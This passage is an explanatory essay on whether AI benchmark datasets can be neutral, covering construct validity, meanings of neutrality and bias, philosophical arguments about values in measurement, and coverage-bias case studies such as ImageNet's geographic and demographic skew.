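# Whether AI benchmark datasets can be neutral, and how their bias is measured, documented and reduced

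## What a benchmark consists of, and what "neutral" and "biased" mean

An AI benchmark is a dataset of test items together with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems on a task by giving every system the same items and ranking them by score. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark only when a community of researchers adopts them as its shared way of comparing methods.

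Benchmarking began as a way to choose which computer to buy. Raji and colleagues recount that customers in the 1960s ran the same program on several machines to compare them, and that by 1976 the US government had libraries of mock programs for its own purchasing. AI researchers adopted a similar practice in the 1980s, when funders had grown wary of the field's promises. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, had speech-recognition researchers work on shared datasets and graded his programme by their scores. According to Kenneth Church, quoted in *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, this led researchers who had objected to two tests a year to test themselves every hour.

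People outside research who have never seen the test questions now act on benchmark scores. In August 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* and asked for comments from users of evaluation reports, including procurement specialists and business decision-makers. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, read the European Union's AI Act as requiring benchmarks of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity before a high-risk system may go on the market.

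### One benchmark from start to score

Suppose a small team builds a quiz of 100 questions to find out which AI system has the best general knowledge.

The team first has to decide what general knowledge is. A benchmark's construct is the ability or property its makers want to measure. Here, the construct could be what people everywhere are likely to know, what is useful to know, or what wins pub quizzes. The team settles on "facts a well-read adult would know" but does not say where the adult lives. Published benchmarks have similar gaps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots. About 78% came with a definition of the construct, and the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested.

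The team then needs items, which are the individual test cases. It could write questions, sample them from an encyclopaedia or have a language model generate them, but it takes them from the quiz books on the office shelf. This gives it 40 on science, 30 on history, 20 on geography and 10 on the arts. This is convenience sampling, and 12% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used no other method. Borrowed items reflect the purposes they were first written for. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a good score on it does not predict how a system will handle large numbers. Questions written for people may also need rewording for a machine. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists this rewording as a separate design decision.

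Each item needs a label, often called the "ground truth", which is the answer that counts as correct. An annotator (a person who writes items or assigns labels) can easily label a question about the chemical symbol for gold. But if the question is "How many continents are there?" and the annotator labels it seven, as American schools teach, a system gets no credit for answering six or five, as schools elsewhere teach.

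The metric is the rule for counting successes. The team chooses exact match, by which "7" scores nothing if the label reads "seven". It also gives zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", which makes guessing free. It could have allowed partial credit, or asked people or another AI model to judge the answers. Exact match appeared in 81% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, but habits are shifting. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used a language model to classify 14,767 papers that introduced or updated tests for such models. The share with a language model as judge rose from 26% in the first eight months of 2024 to 40% in the same months of 2026, while the share with human judges fell from 10% to 5%. (Wang checked whether papers belonged in the collection, but did not check the accuracy of these labels.)

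Now the team has to combine the results. Two systems have taken the quiz:

| | Science (of 40) | History (of 30) | Geography (of 20) | Arts (of 10) | All questions equal | All topics equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 36 | 18 | 12 | 5 | 71% | 65% |
| System B | 28 | 21 | 14 | 7 | 70% | 70% |

System A wins if every question counts equally, but System B wins by five points if the same answers are scored with every topic counting equally.

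Last, the team publishes a ranking: "1. System A, 71%; 2. System B, 70%". It doesn't mention that a score near 70% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a new set of similar questions could easily reverse the order. Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

All of these are designer choices, meaning decisions the team could reasonably have made differently. Some, like the choice of quiz books, hardly felt like decisions at the time.

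### Whether the score means what it seems to mean

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct. The idea comes from psychology, where testers wanted to measure things like personality that nobody can observe directly. The general-knowledge quiz has construct validity to the extent that a high score goes with a lot of general knowledge. A system could score 71 because it knows a great deal, because it was trained on those quiz books, or because it made lucky guesses.

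One way to check is to compare how different tests rank the same systems. Tests of the same construct should produce similar rankings, and tests of different constructs should agree less. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks of the same safety construct often agreed only weakly, while reasoning benchmarks often agreed with benchmarks of other abilities as closely as with each other. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

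These results suggest that a benchmark's name can be a poor guide to what it measures, though they don't settle what any one benchmark measures. As Desai and colleagues point out, weak agreement could mean that two teams defined "safety" differently and each measured its own version well. Reasoning and knowledge scores could agree strongly because developers who improve one tend to improve the other. The BBQ result is harder to explain in these ways. It matters in practice because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that developers report for new commercial models.

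Validity also depends on what a test is claimed to measure. The same 100-question quiz may be a decent measure of what a well-read American knows but a poor measure of what well-read people in general know.

### Four senses of "neutral"

People who call a benchmark neutral, or deny that it is, can mean at least four things.

They may mean that its makers made no choices in designing it. The quiz is not neutral in this sense, because every step above involved a choice. Even if the questions were drawn at random from an encyclopaedia, someone would still have to choose the encyclopaedia.

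People who call a benchmark neutral may mean that no ethical or political values went into it. This is a weaker demand, because many choices, such as accepting "7" for "seven", have little to do with ethics. But deciding whether a well-read adult should know about the Opium Wars or the Super Bowl requires a value judgement about what is important, which facts alone cannot settle. Wang writes that benchmark choices "encode judgments about what matters", and the topics of published tests may reflect such judgements. In the first eight months of 2026, 1,128 papers in Wang's collection tested software and coding, and 149 tested education. These counts can't establish anyone's motives, though. A computer can check code by running it, so the gap may be due as much to convenience as to a view of what matters.

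A third meaning is impartiality between groups of people. The quiz would be neutral in this sense if its questions and labels did not treat one country's common knowledge as general knowledge and another's as trivia.

Finally, they may mean impartiality between the systems under comparison, which is the usual sense in statistics and engineering. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) sets three conditions for it. The comparison must be the main point of the study, with no new method to promote; the authors must be reasonably neutral towards the methods; and they must choose the criteria, methods and datasets rationally. One reason for these conditions is that, of 55 papers comparing methods for sorting data into categories, 43 introduced a new method, and none of those reported that it did worse than the old ones. The other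 12 papers only compared existing methods, and five of them found no clear winner. A later article, *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, calls the conditions very difficult to meet in practice, since researchers usually know some methods better than others or hope that one will win. It cites as an exception a comparison of two curve-fitting techniques by a team with experts on both.

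Boulesteix and colleagues accept that a neutral study still involves choices. They call the choice of methods "a very subjective one" and ask authors to explain it. NIST uses "neutral" in much the same way. In July 2026 it launched a testing programme in which it acts as a "neutral 3rd party" (NIST, 2026). It keeps the test data secret and tests models in the order they arrive. But outside organisations supply the datasets and decide the tasks, and in the early phases NIST picks those organisations partly by how easy their tests will be to add. Even perfectly impartial testing would not settle whether the tasks were the right ones.

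Branford and Kraft describe a case where the problem was trust in the organizations behind a benchmark. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems commissioned by the research company Epoch AI, and the two did not disclose the arrangement until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. It may have kept the promise, but outsiders could not be sure, however good the problems were.

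Three variants of the quiz show how the senses come apart:

| Variant | No designer choices | No ethical or political values | Impartial between groups | Impartial between systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sums with four-digit numbers; no developer has seen them | No | Arguably yes | Largely yes | Yes |
| Questions from American quiz books; an outside tester keeps them secret | No | No | No | Yes |
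| Questions in proportion to each country's population; one developer has seen them | No | No | Yes, between countries | No |

The population variant also shows that two of the senses of "neutral" can conflict. To be impartial between groups, its makers had to decide which groups count (they chose countries, but could have chosen languages or religions) and what equal treatment means. Giving every country the same number of questions would also be even-handed, and would give a small country like Iceland a much larger share. Choosing between these options is an ethical judgement, so a team that wants to be impartial between groups cannot also be value-free.

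### Three senses of "biased"

"Biased" also has more than one meaning. If 60 of the 100 questions concern the United States, the quiz has a coverage bias, meaning that some group, place or topic makes up a larger or smaller share of the dataset than of a stated reference population. Researchers can find this bias by counting, without running an AI system.

Suppose instead that the quiz is multiple choice with four options, and the longest option is correct in 70 of the 100 questions. A program that always picks the longest option would score 70% without any knowledge of the subject. Option length is a hidden cue, a pattern that predicts the label without requiring the ability being tested. A quiz can contain many hidden cues even if its coverage is perfectly balanced.

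The remaining complaint is that scores can favour a group or viewpoint. Suppose a question asks which country a disputed island belongs to, and the label gives one government's answer. A system that gives the other government's answer loses a point, and so does a system that explains the dispute. The continents question has a similar problem on a smaller scale.

### Why bias needs a reference point

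Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. Their example is a self-driving car that learned only from driving in Pittsburgh. Its data may have no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh traffic, but they are badly skewed relative to traffic across the United States, where its makers intend to sell it.

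Whether benchmark data are biased also depends on the population they are compared with. TIMIT, the speech dataset that came out of Wayne's programme, has 630 speakers, of whom 30% are women, and most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments. Women are under-represented relative to the American population. They may not be under-represented relative to the company's staff, but that is the wrong comparison for a product meant for the public.

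A deviation also has to be systematic to be a bias. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) separates bias from random error, which distorts single results but averages out. Even a systematic error is not always a bias in the ordinary sense. The philosopher Thomas Kelly treats bias as systematic departure from a norm, and a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews offers a counterexample, a basketball referee who misjudges the same kind of foul equally often against both teams. Such a referee is incompetent, but most people would not call them biased. Similarly, if the quiz gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, every system that answers Canberra loses the same point, and the error favours no system unless one was trained on the same quiz book.

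Identifying a designer choice requires no such standard. A critic only has to show that the team could reasonably have done something else, such as stopping at 200 questions. To show that the quiz is biased, a critic must also say what it should have matched. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, would further ask whether the departure is undesirable in that setting, and why. Some departures are deliberate. For example, a team that wants to know how well systems answer questions about Iceland needs far more of them than Iceland's share of the world's population would give it, because one or two questions would reveal almost nothing. The resulting quiz has a large coverage bias relative to world population.

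## Arguments for and against the possibility of a neutral dataset

Researchers who criticise benchmarks now largely agree that none is neutral. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and concluded that this literature supports "the notion that no benchmark is neutral". They also found a "strong consensus" that benchmarks are normative instruments, which carry a particular view of how the world is ordered. They found the publications by starting with the paper by Raji and colleagues and following its references and citations. They kept only publications whose main subject was the shortcomings of benchmarks, and by default left out papers that introduce or use a benchmark. The review can therefore show agreement among critics, but it provides little evidence of what the researchers who build and use benchmarks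 think.

The claim has spread beyond the critics, though. *Position* (2026) argues that machine-learning research should value ideas over small gains in score. It calls benchmarks "indispensable infrastructure" but remarks in passing that leaderboards "are not neutral scoreboards".

Five arguments recur in this literature, and they rule out different senses of "neutral".

### Finite selection

Raji and colleagues begin with a Sesame Street book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. It has a room for carrots and a room for things you find on a wall. The last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues think that a benchmark of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" makes the same impossible promise. Their argument runs roughly like this:

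1. A dataset holds a finite number of items.
2. The tasks that could count as language understanding have no clear limit.
3. So every dataset leaves tasks out, and somebody decides which, directly or by picking a procedure.
4. Therefore no dataset is free of designer choices.

This argument is sound, and it rules out neutrality in the sense of having no designer choices. But that is a weak conclusion, because it applies equally to a list of 100 sums. The paper's criticism of how people made those choices is more damaging. In well-known "general" benchmarks, Raji and colleagues found tasks that seemed to have been chosen for convenience, with no theory of the ability being tested. They cite the researcher Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that many of her colleagues had sought the best classifier of irises or mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

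*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives conditions under which a score on a finite dataset is still a good estimate of a model's average error on all cases of the same kind. The test data must be independent of the model, which normally rules out training on them. The items must be independent random draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. A postal service could meet these conditions with a few thousand handwritten digits drawn at random from its own letters. Nobody can draw such a sample for "language understanding", because nobody has defined the population. Raji and colleagues accept narrow tests like the postal one but object to claims that a benchmark measures general ability.

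A choice need not involve a value judgement. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) describes a hypothetical scientist who rolls a die to make a choice that the evidence does not settle. It is hard to say which moral view the scientist has adopted. Similarly, the makers of the general-knowledge quiz could draw 100 questions by lot from 10,000 acceptable ones without making a value judgement. They would not introduce a bias either, since the draw favours no topic systematically.

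However, the lottery only works once the team has a pool of acceptable questions. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's argument that even if facts are neutral, people cannot pursue all of them, and which ones they consider worth pursuing depends on what matters to them. Having to select a finite set of questions therefore also counts against the claim that a benchmark of general ability contains no ethical or political values.

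### Thick concepts

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it describes and evaluates at the same time. Calling someone open-minded describes how they respond to new evidence and praises them for it. "Intelligence" and "toxicity" are also thick. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, again following Anderson, argue that anyone who measures a thick concept must decide what falls under it, and that this decision depends partly on what people consider good or bad. A benchmark for such a concept therefore contains ethical values.

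Labels can be thick too. ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images, took its categories from a hierarchy of words that dates from the 1980s. *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) notes that these categories included "slattern". An annotator who gives that label to a photograph of a woman both describes her as untidy and condemns her for it.

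Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li compare AI benchmarks with IQ tests, whose makers have faced this problem for over a century. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built the first such test in 1905 to help institutions find pupils with learning difficulties and teach them separately. Schools in the United Kingdom later used intelligence tests to sort children into longer, more academic courses and shorter, less academic ones. These uses affected what the tests measured as intelligence.

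Some psychologists have tried to replace the everyday word "intelligence" with a statistical quantity. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman proposed a hidden factor, *g*, to explain this. Researchers attribute up to nearly half of the variance in IQ scores to *g*. In 2019 Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham suggested studying *g* instead of "intelligence", arguing that the boundaries of *g* are a matter of statistical observation.

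Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only what all the tasks have in common. It does not determine how to divide up narrower abilities such as working memory, and psychologists have long worried that *g* itself may change with the set of tasks. Researchers also justify measuring *g* by pointing out that it predicts health, education and occupation. People care about these outcomes, so the justification still depends on values.

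A benchmark team could try to avoid making a value judgement by reporting only how often a system agrees with three particular annotators about 5,000 comments, rather than claiming to measure toxicity. That report would be factual, but hardly anyone would want to know the result unless they thought the annotators were identifying something bad. This leaves the value judgement to readers, which is still an improvement because they can see what they are being asked to accept.

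So a benchmark cannot be value-free if it claims to measure something like intelligence, toxicity or fairness. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li go further, saying that every ranking evaluates as well as describes, since a higher score counts as a success. This seems overstated, because marking a sum correct evaluates the answer without taking an ethical position. The problem arises when someone reports scores on those sums as a measure of intelligence.

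### Inductive risk

Anyone who accepts a claim on incomplete evidence runs the risk of being wrong. Philosophers call this inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that it forces scientists to make value judgements, and Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 with the example of dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants. If scientists wrongly declare dioxins to be highly carcinogenic, regulation will shut down useful businesses for nothing. If they wrongly declare them safe, people may get cancer. Betz, who rejects the argument, sets out its steps:

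1. To give useful advice, scientists must accept or reject plain claims such as "dioxins cause cancer" under uncertainty.
2. To do so, they must decide how great a chance of error they will tolerate.
3. Neither logic nor data determines the tolerable chance of error.
4. Errors can hurt people, so scientists should weigh how bad each error would be, which is a moral judgement.

The choice of metric can also keep a benchmark from being neutral. Suppose a benchmark for medical software has 1,000 scans, of which 10 show a cancer. System A labels every scan healthy, so it misses all 10 cancers but is 99% accurate. System B finds 9 of the 10 but raises 50 false alarms, so its accuracy is 94.9%. Ranking by accuracy puts the useless system first, because a missed cancer and a false alarm lower the score equally. The ranking therefore depends on a judgment that the two errors are equally bad, which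 the benchmark's designers may not have intended to make.

Betz replies that scientists can avoid the judgement by hedging. They can report that A missed 10 cancers with no false alarms and that B missed one with 50, without declaring B better. They can add that B does less harm overall if a missed cancer is worse than about 5.6 false alarms (50 divided by the 9 extra cancers that B finds). Doctors, patients or regulators can then decide how bad each error is. Betz's real-world model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose guidance sets out six levels of understanding and the kind of statement that suits each. For example, scientists who know only the order of magnitude of an effect shouldn't give a precise probability distribution.

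Douglas had anticipated this answer, and argued that someone still has to judge whether the statement of uncertainty is accurate enough, which is also a moral judgement. Betz thinks this takes doubt too far, because a sufficiently cautious claim can be as secure as the claim that coal burns, and policymakers rely on facts of that kind without asking scientists to weigh the consequences of error. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, objects that the panel still has to "translate" its claims for its audience.

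Betz's argument holds for a benchmark's table of errors, because a team can count misses and false alarms without deciding how much each matters. His critics are right about leaderboards and pass marks, since the team can't rank systems or set a pass mark without making that decision. Hedging the report also doesn't change labels that the team has already fixed. If three doctors disagree about a scan, someone has to decide how many of them must see cancer for the scan to be labelled as cancer, and a stricter rule produces different errors from a looser one. The team could publish all three opinions instead, but then it would no longer have a single right answer to score against. Inductive risk therefore rules out value-free rankings and pass marks where errors do unequal harm, but it still allows a value-free record of what each system answered.

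### Path dependence

Benchmarks can also change the field they measure. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that researchers invest in the kinds of model that score well on current benchmarks, which raises those models' scores further, while other kinds fall behind partly for lack of investment. A low score may therefore reflect years of underinvestment as well as a weaker approach.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li use GLUE, a language benchmark from 2018, as an example. Seven of its eight tasks, by the count they cite, involved matching sequences of text. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is particularly good at extracting information from sequences. They ask how much of the transformer's rise was due to tests of this kind, but do not have an answer. They also say that nobody knows how well Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty with explicit probabilities,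 would do with the same money, software and attention as neural networks.

If schools give fewer resources to pupils with low IQ scores, those pupils may do worse in later tests, making the original scores look like accurate predictions. Benchmark categories may reinforce themselves in a similar way. A benchmark that sorts faces into men and women rewards models for reproducing the assumptions in its labels about how men and women look. If people then adjust their appearance so that deployed systems classify them correctly, later photographs will fit the categories better. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li present this as a risk and give no measurements of how often it happens.

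Even if the feedback is strong, the present scores can be accurate. A stopwatch can time two runners accurately when only one has had a coach, but the times don't show which runner has more natural talent. A secret and well-run benchmark can similarly be impartial between two systems as they are today, which is what a buyer needs to know. It cannot show which approach would have won with equal investment, which may matter more to a research funder. Path dependence therefore defeats impartiality between systems only when people treat a comparison of finished products as a comparison of research approaches. The example of gender categories also points to a threat to impartiality between groups, but a less certain one.

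### Situated knowledge

Donna Haraway's essay *Situated Knowledges* (1988) argues that all knowledge comes from people in particular positions, each with a partial view. Branford and Kraft apply this idea, and related work by the philosopher Helen Longino, to benchmarks. They argue that people write every item and label from some social position, and that nobody can check the result from outside all such positions. A dataset that claims to show the world in general therefore presents a partial view as everyone's view.

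The argument from situated knowledge is right that every dataset is made by people with particular backgrounds. This is a good reason to doubt that one team's dataset is impartial between groups, but it doesn't show that every dataset is partial in a way that affects the scores. Suppose one annotator writes that there are seven continents and another writes that 4,212 plus 3,109 is 7,321. If the team hires someone from another country, only the answer about continents is likely to change. Whether an annotator's background matters therefore has to be checked for each kind of item.

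It also does not imply that all views are equally good. As Branford and Kraft describe the position, people can approach objectivity by testing their views against diverse and conflicting ones. On this account, a label that annotators from ten countries accept is better supported than one accepted only by annotators in a single office, though it could still be wrong if the annotators in all ten countries were taught the same error.

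### Whether a benchmark can measure ethics

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical.

LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars in unavoidable accidents. Players chose, for example, whether a car should spare the young or the old, and whether it should spare people crossing legally or jaywalkers. A developer could use the average answers as labels and advertise a car that matches them as more ethical than a competitor's. LaCroix and Luccioni object that the answers record what people say they want, not what a car ought to do. The dilemmas are also poor test items because philosophers designed them to have no agreed answer. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can save them in one case by diverting it towards one person, and in the other by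 pushing one person into its path. Some utilitarians would act in both cases, but a follower of Kant would refuse to push. The cases are useful in philosophy because they bring out such disagreements.

Moral realism is the view that moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of them. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that benchmarks of ethics fail whether or not this view is correct. If it is false, such a benchmark has no ground truth. If it is true, a deployed system will still meet rare situations that no dataset contains, and a bad decision in some of these could do serious harm. They call this the long-tail problem. They take no position on whether moral realism is true, and say only that developers are not entitled to assume it.

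LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a team could test ethics even if there are no moral facts, just as it can test whether software recognises pictures of unicorns although unicorns do not exist. They answer that such a test would measure agreement with social conventions, which may be possible but is not the same as measuring ethics. This is a large concession, because it leaves room for a benchmark whose developers state whose conventions it uses. LaCroix and Luccioni also recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics", because people then have to say which values they mean and whose they are.

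The long-tail argument is weaker. Medical software also meets rare cases that no dataset contains, but a good test can still estimate how often it errs on common ones. The problem is a good reason not to treat a high average score as proof against rare disasters, but it does not show that measurement is impossible. And although moral theories conflict over trolley problems, LaCroix and Luccioni acknowledge that the theories often recommend the same action. A benchmark of cases where they agree would measure something useful, even if a sceptic called it consensus. Their argument does establish that a benchmark of ethics cannot be value-free, and that its makers can't present opinions about dilemmas as moral facts.

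### Benchmarking as structural injustice

Branford and Kraft are less concerned with what a dataset contains than with what benchmarking does to people. They start from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that injustice can arise from many people acting in ordinary and acceptable ways. Young identified five forms, or "faces", of oppression, and Branford and Kraft find four of them in AI benchmarking:

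- **Exploitation:** researchers everywhere work to improve scores on public benchmarks, but mostly the large companies can turn the improvements into products and profit.
- **Marginalisation:** small laboratories cannot afford to compete, and work on less widely used languages gets little attention.
- **Powerlessness:** skilled researchers take part on terms that they did not set, while users have to take the scores on trust.
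- **Cultural imperialism:** one group's idea of a good answer becomes the standard for everyone.

Branford and Kraft use a distinction from the philosopher Maeve McKeown to classify the benchmark race as an avoidable structural injustice. Powerful agents could end such an injustice but do not, as rich states could end homelessness. Branford and Kraft think that no one planned the race but that the leading companies could change it. Those companies are in a strong position. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

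One objection is that anyone can publish a benchmark or enter a model. Branford and Kraft reply that few can get a benchmark widely adopted or profit from the results. Another objection is that some research is expensive. Branford and Kraft call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, produced by a system that counts only expensive work as progress. This second reply is only partly convincing, because large models would be expensive to train even if nobody ranked them. Branford and Kraft do not estimate how much of the disadvantage comes from benchmarks and how much from the price of computing. Public tests can also help outsiders, since an unknown laboratory can use a good score as evidence of its ability.

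If the argument succeeds, it counts against impartiality between groups. These groups are mostly researchers, companies and users, and the problem is how they use benchmarks. Even a dataset that covered the world's population perfectly could be used the same way in the same race, so correcting the items would not answer Branford and Kraft's argument. However, they accept that science will always need some shared standards, and they don't propose abandoning common tests.

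### Why some philosophers defend value-free science

A neutral dataset might be worth aiming for even if it is impossible. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two claims. The value-neutrality thesis holds that scientists can, at least in principle, gather and assess evidence without moral or political judgements. The value-free ideal holds that they should minimise the influence of such judgements. The paper argues that an ideal must be at least partly attainable, and concludes that the value-free ideal seems not to be.

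Defenders of the ideal do not require that it be fully met, since there is still reason to pursue it as far as possible. *Inductive risk*, an article on whether the argument of that name refutes the ideal, describes it as a duty to avoid significant value judgements "as much as possible". Betz also treats it as something to come close to.

Betz wants findings to be value-free because he thinks legitimate institutions should set a democracy's common goals, rather than a handful of experts who build their own morals into the facts. This applies to benchmarks with legal force. If engineers choose a pass mark by their own view of acceptable harm, and a regulator uses it to decide which systems may be sold, the engineers have made a decision they were not elected to make.

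In *Values, bias and replicability*, Sikorski (2024) argues that if scientists may use moral or political values to justify their hypotheses, we must also accept biased methods and other questionable practices. Such practices helped to cause the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed when other researchers repeated the work. A developer who sincerely believes that its model is good for the world could use the same reasoning to justify deleting the benchmark questions that the model got wrong.

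These are serious reasons, but they do not answer the argument from thick concepts, and Betz says his defence does not address it. The reasons also concern how scientists justify findings, so a defender of the ideal can accept that values affect which questions scientists ask.

### Whether all benchmarks are equally suspect

If no benchmark is neutral, a company with a poor score might dismiss the test as biased. This criticism would be useless because it would apply equally to careful and careless benchmarks.

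Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark like an IQ test, as a measuring instrument whose results mean little without further assumptions. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where the measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, support an inference I. In their view, researchers should state the inference, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against each one, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. Benchmarks differ a great deal in how well the evidence supports the inferences drawn from them.

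In the Fragile Families Challenge, for example, researchers tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and all the models did badly. Some wondered whether life outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable. Concluding this from the scores would require ruling out that the sample was too small or that the data left out something important. The more modest conclusion that these models predicted badly from these data needs much weaker assumptions.

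Drawing conclusions about world knowledge from a quiz with American questions requires the false assumption that American quiz books cover the world evenly. A company that wants to dismiss its benchmark score should have to say which assumption fails. In *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, Hoyningen-Huene (2023) argues that value-freedom is at best a criterion of objectivity or a means to it. If so, a benchmark can contain value judgements without being merely a matter of opinion.

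### Limited neutrality

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li still see a role for neutrality. They think ethical values should help decide which tasks a benchmark includes, which kinds of validity matter most and whether to counteract path dependence. Their example is HELM, a 2022 set of tests for language models whose makers openly chose tasks in this way. Once researchers have settled these questions, however, in their view only epistemic values should count in evaluating the results. Epistemic values are standards that help people find the truth, and Thomas Kuhn's well-known list of them includes accuracy, consistency, simplicity, breadth of scope and fruitfulness.

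Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li's position is close to Betz's. Both would let a team decide, for moral reasons, to test knowledge of every country, but not to drop a question because its favourite system had failed it. They still disagree about inductive risk. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li want researchers to consider the social consequences of errors when they set standards of evidence, while Betz would have researchers report the uncertainty and let others weigh those consequences.

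Limited neutrality is the most defensible kind, but it depends on settling questions of value before the results come in, which is not always possible. Suppose someone notices, after the quiz is already running, that the question about the disputed island has two defensible answers. The team can drop the question, accept both answers or keep the original label. It can't choose on evidence alone, because the right choice depends on what the quiz is for. It can at least decide before anyone checks which systems would benefit.

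## Whose world the test items cover, and how gaps are measured and repaired

A dataset can have a large coverage bias even if its makers tried to avoid one. ImageNet, the image collection whose categories included "slattern", is a well-documented case. Its makers wanted to illustrate English nouns and ended up with 21,841 categories. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how ImageNet's makers collected the images. They entered each noun from WordNet, the word hierarchy behind the categories, into several image search engines, and translated the search terms into other languages to get more varied results. Only about one in ten results showed the right thing, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the correct images.

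In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues used web addresses and surrounding text to infer which countries ImageNet's pictures came from. About 45% of the images they could place came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. The US share was somewhat lower in Open Images, a collection of about nine million images from 2016. Of the roughly two million images they could place there, more than 32% came from the United States and 60% from six countries in North America and Europe. These percentages leave out every image without a usable clue to its origin, and such clues may be more common in some countries than in others. Shankar and colleagues accept this uncertainty but doubt that it changes the overall pattern.

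They also looked at how the skew affects a trained system. People in Hyderabad, India, searched the web for pictures that matched ImageNet categories and showed their own community. A program trained on ImageNet often classified their pictures of bridegrooms as chain mail. ImageNet's own test images would hardly have revealed this, because they came from the same kind of search as the training images. Shankar and colleagues think the trouble starts when other people adopt such a dataset for uses it was never meant to serve. They do not blame ImageNet's makers, who built it for particular research purposes.

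### Repair by removing items

Yang and colleagues, some of whom had helped build ImageNet, reviewed its 2,832 categories of people. Twelve graduate students flagged every word that was offensive in itself, such as a slur, or that might offend if someone applied it to a stranger's photograph, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. They flagged 1,593 categories, more than half, which held 600,040 images. The team announced it would remove them all.

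Many of the other 1,239 categories describe something a photograph can't show, such as being a philanthropist. A search engine will still return pictures for these words, but they tend to be stereotypes. A search for Bahamians, for example, brings up people in traditional costume. The team asked online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily each word brought an image to mind. "Rock star" scored 4.86 and "hobbyist" 1.20. Only 158 categories scored 4 or more, and the team recommended using no others to train image-recognition systems. The rating is a rough measure, since "daughter" scored a perfect 5 although nothing visible distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman.

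The team then had workers record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of the people in 100 of the remaining images from each of 139 categories. On average, only 6.2% of the images in a category showed someone with dark skin, but the figure was 66.4% for rappers and 34.5% for basketball players.

To correct such imbalances, Yang and colleagues designed a web tool that discards images from the larger groups. For example, a user who wants equal numbers of male and female programmers can have the tool drop pictures of men until the numbers match. The user chooses the target, which might be equal numbers or census proportions, depending on the purpose. But the tool cannot add pictures. The team estimated that it could balance gender in 131 of the 139 categories, skin colour in 117 and age in 81. Balancing two attributes at once would leave too few images.

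The team also decided not to publish the labels for individual photographs, because a wrong guess about someone's gender or age could distress that person. Outsiders therefore cannot use the labels to calculate disaggregated scores (a separate score for each group). A researcher could balance the images of programmers and still not know whether a system recognised the women less often than the men.

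The repair also did little about geography. Categories of people hold only about 8% of ImageNet's images, and the tool balances gender, skin colour and age, but not country. The version that most researchers use has 1,000 categories, of which only three are of people (bridegrooms, baseball players and scuba divers). The team kept all three, so the repair did not change the test for researchers who used that version to rank systems.

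### Looking up the people and places in test questions

Text is easier to check than photographs, because questions often name people and places that a program can look up. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, ran this kind of check on tests in which a system answers questions, sometimes about a passage of text. They chose 30 benchmarks: the 20 most cited that still had active leaderboards, and the 10 others that appeared most often in reports on 40 leading or popular language models.

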